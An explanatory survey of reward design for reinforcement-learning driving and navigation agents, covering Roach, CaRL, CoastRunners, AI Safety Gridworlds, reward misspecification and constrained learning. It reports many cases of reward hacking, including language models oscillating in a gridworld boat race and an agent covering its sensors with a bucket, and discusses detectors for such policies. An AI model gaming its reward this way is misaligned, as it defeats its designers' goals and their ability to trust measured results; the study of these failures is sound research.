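A racing car has an empty track, but a car in town also needs to slow down for others. Zhang, Liniger and colleagues (2021), in *End-to-End Urban Driving by Imitating a Reinforcement Learning Coach*, dealt with this by calculating a desired speed at every moment. Their agent, Roach, drives with full knowledge of the simulator and then acts as a teacher for a driver that uses only a camera. It makes ten decisions a second, and its reward is the sum of five terms:

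| Term | Points per step |
|---|---|
| Speed | 1 − (difference from the desired speed) / 6, with speeds in metres per second |
| Position | −0.5 for each metre from the centre line of the route |
| Heading | −1 for each radian (57°) away from the direction of the route |
| Steering | −0.1 if the steering changes by more than 0.01 on a scale from −1 to 1 |
| Ending | −1 minus the car's speed for a collision, red light or stop sign; −1 for straying 3.5 metres from the route or standing still for 90 seconds |

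In Roach, the desired speed is 6 metres per second (about 22 km/h) on a clear road and falls to zero as the car approaches an obstacle. The rules for detecting obstacles come from Autopilot, CARLA's hand-written driver, and cover vehicles, pedestrians, red lights and stop signs ahead.

Roach earns 1 point a step when it drives down the middle of a clear lane at the desired speed. If it drives at 4 metres per second, 0.4 metres off centre and 0.1 radians off course, and makes a steering correction, it earns 1 − 0.33 − 0.2 − 0.1 − 0.1 = 0.27, with deductions for speed, position, heading and steering respectively. Roach gets no bonus for reaching its destination. It is given a new one, and the episode continues until something goes wrong.

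A car trained with this reward may not move, because standing still scores better than driving badly, although driving well would score higher still. The position and heading terms can never be positive, so the most a car can get from them is 0. A car standing straight in the middle of an open lane gets 0 for all terms. A car early in training that weaves along at 3 metres per second, 1.5 metres off centre and half a radian off course, gets 0.5 − 0.75 − 0.5 − 0.1 = −0.85 per step.

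### When the hand-written rules are wrong

Zhang and colleagues found that the speed term helped training substantially, but that Roach also learned faulty behaviour because of errors in the obstacle detector. On multi-lane roads it slowed down for cars in neighbouring lanes, because the detector had counted them as obstacles during training. It also tended to collide after right turns. The detector covers a sector of about 40 degrees and misses vehicles and pedestrians to the right, so the desired speed stayed high when the car should have braked. They recommended either a better detector or a reward based directly on the simulation state, without the detector's rules.

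Even with a perfect detector, the best policy under Roach's reward is to stay behind a van that has broken down in the car's lane. Close behind the van the desired speed is zero, so a car that waits there earns 1 point a step, the most the formula allows. Pulling out loses points for position and heading, and ends the episode if the car goes more than 3.5 metres from the planned line. Waiting also ends the episode after 90 seconds, but that is 900 steps away, and with γ = 0.99 a point at that distance is worth about a ten-thousandth of a point now.

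Jaeger and colleagues argue that rewards of this kind limit the agent to the quality of the rules, but the limit isn't strict. In one of Zhang and colleagues' tests with busy traffic, Roach reached a driving score of 95, while Autopilot, which uses the same obstacle rules, scored 87. Roach ran far fewer red lights, perhaps because doing so ended its episodes in training. An agent can outperform the driver whose rules are in its reward, at least where the other reward terms or the end of the episode correct the rules' mistakes. Where nothing corrects those mistakes, as with the van, better training only makes the car follow the rules more closely.

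### Waiting for the next red light

Some versions of Roach learned to wait at green lights because a stationary car earns the full reward for speed once the light turns red. This habit appears early in training and often fades later, which a short calculation may explain.

Suppose a car is standing at a light that will stay green for 3 seconds, or 30 steps, and then turn red for a long time. If the car waits, it earns nothing while the light is green and then 1 point a step, which is worth 0.99³⁰ × 100 = 74 points. An expert that drives off earns 1 point a step from the start, which is worth 100. But a beginner that drives at the right speed and crashes after 10 seconds gets about 61. With these numbers, waiting is better for any car that would crash within about 14 seconds.

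As the car's driving improves, going at green becomes the better choice, but a weaker form of the habit can survive. The trained car slowed from 4 to 3 metres per second before a green light, which cut its speed reward from 0.67 to 0.5 points a step. This loss is small if slowing makes the car more likely to catch the red light, where it collects a full point per step without any risk.

### Rewarding only the route

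CaRL, Jaeger and colleagues' agent, follows Zhang and colleagues' second suggestion. As explained earlier, its reward is the percentage of the route covered in each step, multiplied by factors for lesser faults, with a small deduction for a collision or red light. The factors, or soft penalties, are:

| Fault | Factor |
|---|---|
| Driving on the pavement or in an opposing lane | 0 |
| Driving off the lane centre, except at junctions | Falls from 1 at the centre to 0 at the lane marking |
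| Speeding | Falls from 1 at the limit to 0 at 8 km/h above it |
| On course to hit something within one second | 0.5 for the next 500 steps |
| Harsh acceleration, braking or turning | Between 0.5 and 1 for the next 500 steps, depending on how many of six comfort limits the car exceeds |

A car that covers one metre of a one-kilometre route in a step earns 0.1 points. If it is halfway between the lane centre and the marking while driving 2 km/h over the limit, it earns 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.75 = 0.0375 points instead. It can't recover the difference later, because it can cover that metre only once.

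For the same reason, the total can't exceed 100 points. Multiplying the terms also prevents the car from making up for a lack of progress with good lane position, as it partly can when the terms are added.

The episode ends, and the agent loses the reward for the rest of the route, if it collides with something, leaves the road, runs a red light or stop sign, strays more than 30 metres from the route, or stands still for more than 90 seconds. Soft penalties reduce the reward without ending the episode, so the agent can break a rule when obeying it would lose more. For example, passing a broken-down van might take 30 metres in the opposing lane, which loses 3 points on a one-kilometre route, whereas staying behind the van loses all the reward for the route beyond it.

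Jaeger and colleagues kept the deduction for a collision or red light at 1 point so that an untrained car would not lose points by starting to drive. As a result, CaRL's reward fails Knox and colleagues' test. Without discounting, a car that drives flawlessly and then crashes halfway earns 50 − 1 = 49 points, while a parked car earns 0. The reward works for training, but it would be a poor guide to whether a car is safe enough for the road.

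Jaeger and colleagues say that their reward specifies what to do and leaves open how to do it. That is mostly true, but the factors for lane position and comfort do prescribe how to drive. Without the lane factor, the agent still learned to drive but ignored lanes and used the whole road. Including lane position is reasonable because it affects other road users, and here the lane factor can only reduce the points the car earns by making progress.

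Changing the reward wasn't enough to get the car to choose its own lane. CARLA's route planner decides in advance which lanes to use and where to change between them. Roach has to follow this plan, so it may stop on a highway to wait for a gap, or pull across into another car. CaRL's reward allows other lanes, but early versions still followed the planned one, probably because the network had learned to steer by the route drawn on its input image. Jaeger and colleagues then drew the route only inside junctions and gave the car a wider view. Collisions with vehicles fell by about a third, but the car took more wrong turns, and its driving score, measured before they scaled up training, dropped from 41 to 31.

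### What the comparison with Roach shows

Jaeger and colleagues compared the two rewards. The simple reward's best driving score was 38 and Roach's was 34, a difference smaller than the variation between Roach's five training runs. The stronger finding is that the simple reward kept working with the larger mini-batch, while Roach's did not.

This matters because large batches let many simulators collect data in parallel. With 10 million training steps and batches of 1,024, a later version of CaRL scored 31, less than half of what it reached with 300 million steps and batches of 16,384. The driving scores on this benchmark, which includes staged emergencies and traffic at up to 80 km/h, were:

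| Driver | Method | Driving score |
|---|---|---|
| PDM-Lite | Hand-written rules | 73 |
| CaRL | Reinforcement learning, simple reward | 64 |
| PlanT | Imitation of PDM-Lite | 62 |
| Roach | Reinforcement learning, detailed reward | 22 |
| Think2Drive | Reinforcement learning, detailed reward | 7 |

CaRL had about a seventh as many vehicle collisions as Roach. The reward can't be credited with the whole 42-point gap, because CaRL also had 30 times as much training data, different training settings and a wider view of the road. Think2Drive's score is the least certain because Jaeger and colleagues rebuilt it without access to the original code.

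PDM-Lite receives information about which emergency is coming and uses special rules to handle it, an advantage it would not have on a real road. It also drives more slowly, averaging 12.5 km/h compared with CaRL's 16.4 km/h. CaRL's most common failures are missing highway exits and being hit from behind by cars that run red lights.

It is also not entirely clear why Roach's reward failed with the larger batch. Jaeger and colleagues collected four times as much driving between updates, so if the total amount of driving stayed the same, the network was updated only a quarter as many times. By the end of training the car had begun to accelerate but had not learned to steer, so longer training might have helped. But the simple reward improved under the same conditions, so fewer updates can't be the whole explanation.

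### The case for detailed rewards

The simple reward was 13 points worse at the small batch size. A team with one computer and a slow simulator may be limited to small batches, so Roach's reward could be the better choice for them. Earlier researchers had good reason to add detail to their rewards. Simple rewards had worked for lane keeping on empty roads and for racing alone, but several groups found them insufficient in traffic.

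How often an agent needs rewards may also depend on the learning algorithm. PPO learns from sums of many rewards along a drive, so a late reward can affect how it updates earlier actions. Q-learning and related methods rely more on the estimated value of the next state, so they may need more frequent rewards. Jaeger and colleagues raise this possibility but tested only PPO.

Adding terms helped CaRL in one case. nuPlan's score is partly a weighted sum of route completion, time to collision, speed-limit compliance and comfort. When CaRL's reward added these terms with the same weights instead of multiplying them, its score rose from 91.3 to 93.9 with recorded traffic and from 90.6 to 93.1 with reacting traffic. Both results were better than those of the best hand-written planner. But the training data was also doubled, so the reward may explain only part of the improvement.

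The same kind of additive reward made driving worse in CARLA, where cars got stuck standing still. An agent can't easily settle into standing still in nuPlan, because each scene begins with the car already moving at a human driver's speed, and a car that stops may be hit by recorded traffic. This suggests that additive terms are safer when the starting conditions keep the car away from that bad local optimum.

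A later nuPlan experiment, in *DriveMLP* (2026), also supports a speed term. Removing it lowered the score from 90.4 to 87.4 with recorded traffic and from 86.5 to 84.9 with reacting traffic. Poor scaling of another term lowered the score far more. The full reward passes a distance through an exponential function, and using the raw distance instead cut the score with recorded traffic to 50.5.

### Driving rewards since CaRL

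Detailed additive rewards remain in use. The CARLA agents in *Dreaming Across Towns* (2026) earn points for progress and for arriving, but at every step they lose 10 times the square of their distance from the planned path, with the distance capped at 1.5 metres. They also lose 1 point for each metre per second above or below a target speed of 5 metres per second. A car one metre off the path loses as much as one that is 10 metres per second away from the target speed. Such trade-offs between penalties are hard to justify from the designer's goals, and they determine when the car will leave its path.

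Other designs combine the two approaches. *VILTA* (2026) multiplies four scores for driving style, so high scores in three can't make up for a very low score in the fourth, and then adds a reward for following the car in front at a safe distance. *CRAFT* (2026) takes its progress, route and safety terms from CaRL, but its multiplier also penalises deviations in heading. *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (2026) compares a simple reward with a detailed one for agents that train against each other.

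In *Driving Beyond Privilege* (2025), one agent first trains with a dense reward and learns a world model, a network that predicts how the scene will change. A second agent uses that model while training on a sparse reward for completing the task. The dense reward can then help the second agent understand traffic without giving it points for a particular lane position or speed.

*CLEAR* (2026) uses PPO to train a driver that works from camera images. Training failed with mini-batches of 256 and improved steadily up to 4,096, with 100 million samples. This benefit from scale agrees with Jaeger and colleagues' results for their simple reward, although the experiment varied the amount of data and the batch size and did not compare rewards.

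*PlanRL* (2026) reports higher driving scores and success rates than both Roach and CaRL. Its agent plans a path, whereas the other two control the steering and pedals directly, so the advantage may have little to do with the reward. The tests also used older CARLA benchmarks, while Jaeger and colleagues had trained the released version of CaRL for a newer one. With an added emergency-braking rule, Roach had a higher success rate than PlanRL's agent on one set of routes. A hand-written rule can therefore be useful as a safeguard added after training, when it doesn't affect the reward the agent learns from.

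Traffic lights remain a problem. *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (2026) describes agents trained on a map of Tartu, Estonia, where the developers hope to put them on real streets. The agents usually turned from the correct lane and crossed junctions without colliding in specially built tests. But they ignored stop signs and found a way to exploit the reward at the stop lines of traffic lights.

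## Rewards that omit or mismeasure part of the task

A reward function can use only quantities that a simulator or sensor provides. Designers therefore reward things that usually accompany success, such as a game score or the average speed of traffic, and leave out drawbacks they don't expect to matter. Roach waited at green lights because its reward used matching a desired speed as a measure of good driving. In the cases below, a score replaces the goal, a sensor misses the relevant event, an average measures the wrong thing, or the reward omits a drawback.

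### A game score instead of a finished race

In the video game CoastRunners, boats race round a course. Players get points for hitting targets along the route, but not directly for progress round the course. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent that the company trained on this score, assuming that a high score would mean a finished race.

The agent found a lagoon where three targets reappeared shortly after being hit. It drove in a wide circle, timing each lap to hit them as they reappeared. While doing this, it caught fire, rammed other boats and drove against the direction of the race. It did not need to finish the race to score well. Its score was on average 20% higher than that of human players, and higher than any boat could get by completing the course normally.

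DeepMind (2020), in *Specification gaming*, treats the targets as a shaping reward that changed the best policy. The same fault made Randløv and Alstrøm's bicycle ride in circles. A bonus for finishing would help only if it were larger than the reward the boat could still collect in the lagoon. OpenAI proposed learning from human demonstrations, adding human feedback, or inferring a sensible goal from many similar games, but reported testing none of these on the boat.

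### The boat race on a grid

Leike, Martic and colleagues (2017), in *AI Safety Gridworlds*, rebuilt the problem in a grid small enough to check by hand. The track is a ring of eight cells around a central block, with an arrow tile in the middle of each side. The boat gets 3 points for entering an arrow tile clockwise and loses 1 point at each of the episode's 100 steps. A separate score, hidden from the agent, measures clockwise movement minus anticlockwise movement.

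- A lap takes eight steps and crosses four arrow tiles, so it earns 4 × 3 − 8 = 4 points.
- Stepping onto an arrow tile and back again takes two steps and earns 3 − 2 = 1 point. Eight steps of this also earn 4 points.

The boat can collect 50 points in an episode by racing or by going nowhere. From a corner cell, both policies also produce rewards in the same order, +2 and then −1, so changing the discount factor can't make one policy's return higher than the other's. Although the reward function values the two policies equally, going nowhere is easier to learn.

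Subtracting 3 points when the boat backs off an arrow tile would fix this, because the boat would then lose 2 points each time it went back and forth. Leike and colleagues point out that the original reward is not potential-based. But a potential that depended only on the boat's position would return to its starting value after every lap, so without discounting it would add nothing for laps either, and the designer has to include laps in the true reward.

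Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, presented the same race to language models as a grid of text characters and shortened episodes to 50 steps. The prompt listed the possible actions but didn't explain the goal or the rewards. In 50 steps, either policy can earn at most 25 points, and a boat that always moves clockwise scores about 50 on the hidden measure.

| Model | Reward | Hidden score |
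|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 24.1 | 48.4 |
| GPT-5-mini | 9.4 | 12.7 |
| Qwen3-235B-Instruct | −19.9 | −9.1 |
| Qwen3-235B-Instruct, told to complete laps | 6.8 | 22.0 |
| Qwen2.5, 7 and 14 billion parameters, after reinforcement learning | about 22 | about 0 |

Çağatan and Zhao describe GPT-5-mini as exploiting the reward because, in one recorded episode, it moved back and forth between two cells from step 36 onwards. But its average reward was well under half of what Qwen3-235B-Thinking earned by completing laps, so poor play explains the result at least as well. The trained Qwen2.5 models are a clearer example of exploitation, because they earned almost the maximum reward while making no progress round the track.

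Çağatan and Zhao attribute this to a failure of exploration: the models found the back-and-forth movement at once and never tried a full lap. A standard bonus for more varied actions didn't change the outcome. More exploration seems unlikely to help, because by the reward arithmetic a model that discovered the lap would earn no more from it. Only a change to the reward could make switching worthwhile.

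### A sensor that misses the event

A well-known example of a faulty sensor signal is a robot vacuum cleaner that learned to drive backwards. Its owner rewarded it for speed and penalised it whenever its bumper registered a hit, but it had no bumpers at the back. The story comes from a 2018 Twitter post by a user writing as Custard Smingleigh and has since appeared in collections of such failures. It is an anecdote about a home project, and no published experiment supports it.

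The mechanism is still plausible. If the robot earns 1 point per second for moving at full speed and loses 5 for each bumper hit, driving forwards for ten seconds with one collision earns 5 points. Reversing for ten seconds earns 10, even if the robot hits the furniture several times, provided that it keeps moving. This is because the reward function penalises only presses of a front switch, although the owner wanted to penalise collisions.

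Leike and colleagues built a controlled version of this fault, a tomato garden in which the agent earns points for every plant that looks watered to it. Plants dry out at random, and the agent is supposed to keep watering them. But one cell contains a bucket that the agent can put over its head, which makes all the plants look watered. The agent can therefore earn the maximum reward by standing in that cell while the plants dry out.

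When Çağatan and Zhao ran this task, GPT-5-mini earned a reward of 13.3, but the plants it actually watered were worth only 3.4. Qwen3-235B-Instruct earned 5.0 on both measures, so the bucket did not inflate its reward, possibly because the model never found it.

A simulator detects when two objects touch, so a designer can penalise the collision itself. On a real machine, the penalty depends on sensors. The vacuum's owner could have added a rear bumper or checked whether the wheels had stalled. Penalising reverse gear would have been a weaker fix, since the robot might have found another way to hit things without pressing the switch. Leike and colleagues favour methods that let the agent learn about the same state from several sources, so that it can discard a reading that the others contradict.

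### Average speed instead of journey time

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, deliberately tested flawed rewards. In one task, cars join a motorway from a slip road. A model of human driving controls most of them, and a trained policy sets the acceleration of the automated ones. The true reward favours short journeys and gentle acceleration. For training, Pan and colleagues replaced journey time with a seemingly equivalent measure, the average speed of all the cars.

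Policies with small neural networks let the automated car merge, which slowed the motorway traffic slightly. Policies with larger networks stopped the car on the slip road. This let the many cars on the motorway keep their speed, which raised the average speed but left the people in the stopped car stuck.

To see why this works, suppose 20 cars are driving at 20 metres per second, and a merging car would slow them all to 18 while driving at 15 itself. Each car has a kilometre to go.

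| | Average speed | Average journey time |
|---|---|---|
| The car merges | 17.9 m/s | 56 s |
| The car waits five minutes | 19.0 m/s while it waits | 64 s |

A stationary car lowers the average speed by at most its own share, here 1/21, however long it waits, while its journey time keeps growing. Average speed therefore undercounts a long delay to one person, and the policy gets a higher reward by concentrating the whole delay on that person.

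Pan and colleagues call this an ontological error, because the reward uses the wrong quantity to represent congestion. In a separate test, they made the reward's scope too narrow by measuring speed only near the merge. Slow traffic elsewhere then does not lower the reward. Similarly, a city that monitors only its motorways may push congestion onto side streets. A third kind of error gives the right quantities the wrong weights. All three kinds lowered the true reward in at least one traffic task, although setting the penalty for acceleration too low did not.

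### More capable agents and sudden changes

Pan and colleagues built nine flawed rewards for traffic, epidemic policy, insulin dosing and an Atari game. They trained networks of different sizes, the largest 100 to 10,000 times bigger than the smallest, depending on the task. Larger networks generally earned more of the flawed reward, but with five of the nine rewards they earned less of the true reward.

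The researchers also made agents more capable in ways other than increasing their size. In the traffic task, they varied how coarsely they rounded the car's acceleration. Less coarse rounding gave the agent finer control, which left the flawed reward roughly unchanged but lowered the true one. In the Atari game, longer training at first improved both rewards, but then the true reward declined.

In four of the five harmful cases, the decline was abrupt. The automated car merged when the network was below a certain size and stopped when it was larger, with little in between. A team that tests a small network and extrapolates from its results could miss such a change. Checking whether the flawed and true rewards are correlated also gives little protection, because the correlation was positive in most of the tasks, including some where training on the flawed reward did damage. Only the average-speed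 reward in the merging task was negatively correlated with the true reward.

Pan and colleagues tried to detect bad policies without measuring the true reward. Their three detectors compared a new policy's actions with those of a policy that people had checked, in the same situations, and raised an alarm when the two differed too much. They measured how often each detector gave a randomly chosen bad policy a higher alarm score than a randomly chosen good one, where guessing would achieve 50%. The detectors achieved 53%, 55% and 71% for the stopped merge. On the narrow-scope reward, the detector that had achieved 71% reached only 57%, while the other two reached 75%.

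These tests were small. The stopped-merge test used 23 policies, seven of which one of the researchers had labelled as bad. But the weak results make sense, because a policy can drive quite differently from a trusted one and still be good. Where a designer can measure journey time, including it in the reward is safer.

### A collision with no cost

Habitat is a simulator in which virtual robots learn to find their way through scanned buildings. By default, a robot that drives into a wall slides along it instead of stopping. Kadian, Truong and colleagues (2019) found in *Sim2Real Predictivity* that trained agents had learned to press into walls and slide round corners, taking shortcuts that no real robot could take.

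The measure of success, success weighted by path length (SPL), encouraged robots to slide along obstacles. SPL is zero for a failed attempt. For a successful one, it is the length of the shortest route divided by the length of the route taken, up to a maximum of 1. A robot that travels 8 metres when the shortest route is 6 metres scores 0.75. SPL had no penalty for touching a wall, and Habitat measured each step as a straight line from start to end, so a slide round an obstacle counted as a short path through it.

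To see how this affected real robots, Kadian and colleagues scanned a 6.5 by 10 metre room with cardboard obstacles and built a virtual copy. They trained nine agents in other simulated buildings for 500 million steps each, then ran them in both the real room and the copy, making 810 attempts in total. The real robot, a small wheeled model called LoCoBot, stopped when it hit something.

All but one of the agents succeeded almost every time in the simulated room, but their success rates varied widely on the robot. The correlation between simulated and real success was only 0.18, where 1 would mean that the simulator predicted differences between agents perfectly. When Kadian and colleagues switched sliding off in the simulated tests, the correlation rose from 0.18 to 0.84 for success and from 0.60 to 0.88 for SPL.

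They write that policies which exploit sliding fail disastrously on a real robot, but their own measurements show a smaller effect. The table shows SPL for the three agents that navigated with a depth camera. Motion noise means random errors in the simulated robot's movements during training.

| Training | Real room | Simulated homes and offices, sliding on | The same, sliding off |
|---|---|---|---|
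| Sliding on, no motion noise | 0.64 | 0.66 | 0.35 |
| Sliding off, half noise | 0.59 | 0.68 | 0.59 |
| Sliding off, full noise | 0.74 | 0.78 | 0.53 |

The agent trained with sliding lost almost half its score in the simulated buildings when sliding was switched off, so it clearly depended on sliding. But in the real room it did better than one of the other two agents. Among agents with an ordinary colour camera, the one trained with sliding did best on the robot, scoring 0.61 against 0.33 and 0.44. Motion noise varied along with sliding, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of either on training, and a small room with a few boxes may offer little to gain from sliding. The results are convincing evidence that sliding made the simulator's scores misleading, but much weaker evidence that training with it made agents perform worse on the real robot.

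Switching sliding off changes the simulator's physics but not the reward. An agent that hits a wall then loses time, because it has to turn away before it can move on. Researchers adopted this fix quickly. *Bi-directional Domain Adaptation for Sim2Real Transfer of Embodied Navigation Agents* (2020) turns sliding off and also counts an attempt as a failure after more than 40 collisions. But according to *What does really matter in image goal navigation?* (2025), Habitat still had sliding on by default, and the published code for one method, FGPrompt, left it on for both training and testing.

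### Traffic lights and stop signs in Tartu

*What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen, University of Tartu, August 2026) reports several such faults in a single driving system. Up to 32 simulated cars share a small area of the city's map and learn by driving among copies of themselves. Each car earns 0.25 points for reaching a waypoint, and waypoints are about five seconds apart. It loses points for collisions, leaving the road, harsh acceleration and crossing the stop line at a red light. It also earns small rewards for keeping to its lane and moving along the road. The weights of most reward terms vary from car to car, and each car observes its own weights.

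The red-light penalty has a loophole because a stop line covers only the lane leading into the junction. A car can swing into the oncoming lane, drive past the end of the line and enter on red without a penalty. In tests, Sisask and colleagues set the weights to their maximum, so crossing the line would have lost 1 point. The heading term deducts about 0.025 points per step when a car faces against its lane. If the simulator applies this term in the oncoming lane, a one-second detour (ten steps) loses about 0.25 points, the value of one waypoint. Many cars trained with far smaller heading weights, so the detour would have lost them very little.

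Sisask and colleagues examined 110 red-light offences in CARLA and found this manoeuvre in about 16% of them. The other 84% came from a difference between the rule used in training and the one used in testing. Their training reward penalises a car that touches the stop line while the light is red. CARLA's test also penalises a car that crossed the line legally but hadn't fully entered the junction when the light changed.

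They propose an extra penalty for driving through a junction on red, but have not tested it. The penalty would need an exception for cars that entered on green, or it would punish them for clearing the junction. It is also unclear why Gigaflow, the earlier self-play system they were trying to reproduce, ran very few red lights, since they believe its reward treats traffic lights in much the same way.

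Sisask and colleagues chose not to penalise cars for driving over stop lines, because the map of Tartu marks stop signs and give-way signs with the same kind of line and give-way signs are far more common there. In CARLA the cars ignored stop signs unless other traffic gave them a reason to stop. Of 117 recorded offences, 62% happened when there was no other vehicle to give way to. In 24% the car stopped for another vehicle, but before or after the line. In the remaining 14% it drove on and created a dangerous situation.

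### Rules that emerged without a reward

Some traffic rules are useful even to a driver that gets no reward for obeying them. Sisask and colleagues built test scenes in Tartu to find out which of these rules the cars had learned.

**Choosing the correct lane.** In 128 scenes, the car started in the wrong lane for its turn. It turned from the correct lane in all but one of them. It usually changed lanes at once before right turns, but before left turns it waited until one to three seconds before the junction. A considerate driver would change lanes earlier.

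The cars learned to avoid each other at junctions without learning who has priority. In 63 scenes, two cars would have collided if neither had changed speed. None collided, but the car on the main road gave way in 59% of these scenes, even though the other car had the stop line. When the researchers hid the stop lines from the cars, only one scene turned out differently.

When a pedestrian was waiting at the kerb to cross, the car stopped in 39% of 64 scenes. When the pedestrian was already walking, it stopped in 14%, passed behind the pedestrian in 71% and cut across in front in 15%.

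This pattern fits the rewards. To avoid collisions and reach its waypoints, a car needs to be in a workable lane and negotiate with other cars, so it learns to do both. Priority is a convention, and cars that all run the same policy can avoid collisions just as well with a different one. That convention may fail among human drivers, who expect the car at the stop line to wait. Two of the Transformer policy's 16 collisions with road users in CARLA happened because it didn't give way at a four-way stop.

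### How the Tartu policies scored

Sisask and colleagues trained Deep Sets networks, which condense everything the car observes into a short summary, and Transformers, which can relate each observed object to the others. The first three rows give CARLA driving scores, and the last gives a combined score that Gigaflow's developers devised for Waymax.

| Test | Deep Sets | Transformer | Gigaflow |
|---|---|---|---|
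| CARLA Leaderboard 1.0 | 30 | 29 | 93 |
| LAV | 27 | 17 | 99 |
| Longest6 | 18 | 23 | 92 |
| Waymax | 93.6 | 96.4 | 99.2 |

On the LAV routes, the Transformer completed 80% of the distance and Deep Sets completed 52%, but the Transformer had the lower driving score. It committed more than three times as many red-light offences, each of which lowers the score. As in Pan and colleagues' experiments, the policy that did better on what its reward measured did worse on the full task.

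The reward does not explain the whole gap to Gigaflow, which used a network about ten times as large and trained on CARLA's own maps. The Tartu policies had never seen those maps, and they left the planned route in 45% of the CARLA runs and got stuck in 17%. In some of the stuck runs, the car had pulled out to overtake and met an oncoming car, both braked, and neither gave way. However, the Transformer's rates of collision with vehicles and pedestrians were broadly similar to Gigaflow's.

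Some of the missing rules would be easy to add to the reward, such as a penalty for driving past a pedestrian who is waiting to cross. Rules about giving way at a stop line are harder to add. Sisask and colleagues have yet to find a general way to compute whether a car gave way, because that depends on who else was approaching and what they would have done. For rules like this, Sisask and colleagues suggest combining self-play with recordings of human drivers.

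## Limiting crashes by constraint, and training over many reward weights

A designer may want at most one crash in 1,000 trips but can't specify that limit directly in an ordinary reward function. The designer has to choose a crash penalty, train the car, count its crashes, then adjust the penalty and retrain. Constrained reinforcement learning takes the crash limit as an input and adjusts the penalty during training. Reward conditioning instead trains one driver under many sets of reward weights, and the designer chooses which set to use after training.

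### A limit instead of a price

The constrained approach keeps crashes out of the reward and counts them as a separate cost. If each crash costs 1 and ends the episode, and there is no discounting, a policy's expected cost C(π) is the share of its trips that end in a crash. The task is to

maximise J(π) subject to C(π) ≤ d,

where J(π) is the expected return and d is the limit, for example 0.001 for one crash in 1,000 trips.

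The usual method combines the two in one formula, the Lagrangian:

L(π, λ) = J(π) − λ × (C(π) − d).

The multiplier λ can't be negative. Training adjusts the policy to increase L and adjusts λ to decrease it. If a policy crashes more often than the limit allows, C(π) − d is positive and L falls without bound as λ grows, so that policy can't be the solution. If a policy crashes less often than the limit allows, L is smallest at λ = 0, where it equals the return.

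For any given λ, the term λd is the same for every policy, so the best policy is the one that maximises J(π) − λC(π). This is ordinary reinforcement learning with a crash penalty of λ, and PPO can handle it unchanged. The slope of L with respect to λ is −(C(π) − d). Moving λ against that slope, with a step size η, gives the update

λ ← max(0, λ + η × (C(π) − d)).

This example uses Isele's junction again, with a limit of one crash in 100 crossings, η = 200 and λ starting at zero. The crash rates below are invented, and the rest follows from the formula.

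| Update | Measured crash rate | Change in λ | New λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | +18 | 18 |
| 2 | 5% | +8 | 26 |
| 3 | 2% | +2 | 28 |
| 4 | 0.5% | −1 | 27 |
| 5 | 1% | 0 | 27 |

A crash now loses the car 27 points, although nobody chose that number. If the designer doubled every other reward, the update would eventually double λ too, and the car would drive the same way. A fixed penalty would become half as strong relative to the other rewards.

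If driving faster means crashing more, the best policy under a crash limit speeds up until its crash rate reaches the limit d, because crashes below the limit lose the car only the rewards it misses by crashing. A fixed penalty, by contrast, gives the car a reason to avoid every additional crash.

### Parked cars and swinging penalties

Knox and colleagues recommended leniency early in training, but the update does the opposite and raises the penalty fastest when the car drives worst. After the first update in the table, the penalty λ is 18 and the car still crashes on 10% of its crossings. At this junction, a car that crashes this often gets a higher return from parking than from driving once the penalty passes 17, so it may learn to park.

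A parked car never crashes, so λ then falls by 200 × 0.01 = 2 points at each update, and driving soon becomes worthwhile again. A fixed penalty of 18 would never fall. But recovery is slow under a strict limit, such as one crash in 100,000. λ then falls by only 0.002 per update, so reversing the increase from a single update at a 10% crash rate takes about 10,000 updates.

The penalty can also swing back and forth. Suppose the car at the junction can either go at once and crash on 2% of crossings, or wait three seconds for a gap and crash on 0.5%. By the earlier arithmetic, going has the higher return when λ is below 9, and waiting does when λ is above 9. Neither option has a crash rate of exactly 1%, so λ rises by 2 when the car goes, falls by 1 when it waits, and keeps crossing 9. The crash rate averages 1% over many updates, but the finished car crashes at either 2% or 0.5%, depending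 on when training stops.

The best policy within the limit is to go immediately on a random third of crossings. *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Roy, Girgis and colleagues, 2021) points out that constrained problems may have no best policy without randomness, though ordinary reinforcement learning problems always do. A real network also takes many updates to respond to a new penalty, which makes the swings wider. A smaller η reduces the swings, but the car then spends longer above the limit.

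λ rises only after the car has crashed too often, so the crash limit applies only to the finished policy, not to training. This is harmless in a simulator but would be unacceptable for a car learning on real roads. Much of the research on constrained learning tries to keep the agent within the limit throughout training.

Because crashes are rare, it is hard to learn from a large fixed penalty and also hard to measure whether an agent meets a strict limit. If the limit is one crash in 2,000 trips and each update uses 100 trips, an agent that crashes at exactly the limit rate will record no crashes in about 19 of every 20 updates. In the other update, its measured crash rate will be at least 20 times the limit.

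Because the limit applies to an average, a policy can meet it and still cause rare, severe crashes. If a scraped bumper counts as 0.01 toward the limit and a death counts as 1, a policy that kills one person has the same total as one that scrapes 100 bumpers. The designer can set a separate limit for each kind of crash, each with its own multiplier, but someone still has to decide how many deaths to allow, because the mathematics doesn't determine that number.

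### When requirements multiply

The best-known early test of these methods in navigation is Safety Gym, which Ray, Achiam and Amodei released in 2019. Simulated robots have to reach goals among hazards, and contact with a hazard counts as a cost, separate from the reward. Roy and colleagues cite it as one of several studies in which Lagrangian methods found good policies that met the cost limits by the end of training.

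Their own motivation was the time designers lose tuning weights by hand. They built an arena in which an agent gets a reward for progress and for reaching a goal. The agent also has to look at a marker 90% of the time, stay off lava 99% of the time and avoid running out of energy 99% of the time. At first they enforced these requirements with the usual penalty for each step in which the agent broke one. They tried seven weights for each penalty, from 0.1 to 10 times the scale of the main reward, and trained every combination for 3 million steps.

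| Requirements | Training runs | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Marker | 7 | All met the requirement, and many also navigated well |
| Marker and lava | 49 | 2 met both and navigated well |
| Marker, lava and energy | 343 | None met all three and navigated well |

The agent ignored the requirements when their weights were low and neglected the goal when the weights were high. The lava requirement was much harder to reconcile with the task than the marker requirement, because the lava lay in the agent's way. The number of runs also grows sevenfold with each added requirement, so five requirements would need 16,807 runs.

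The last row doesn't prove that no good weights exist. In theory, if some policy can meet all the limits, there is a set of weights under which the best such policy ties for the highest return. A grid of seven values can easily miss those weights, and an experienced designer would search more selectively. Still, the result fairly illustrates how quickly the effort of guessing weights grows.

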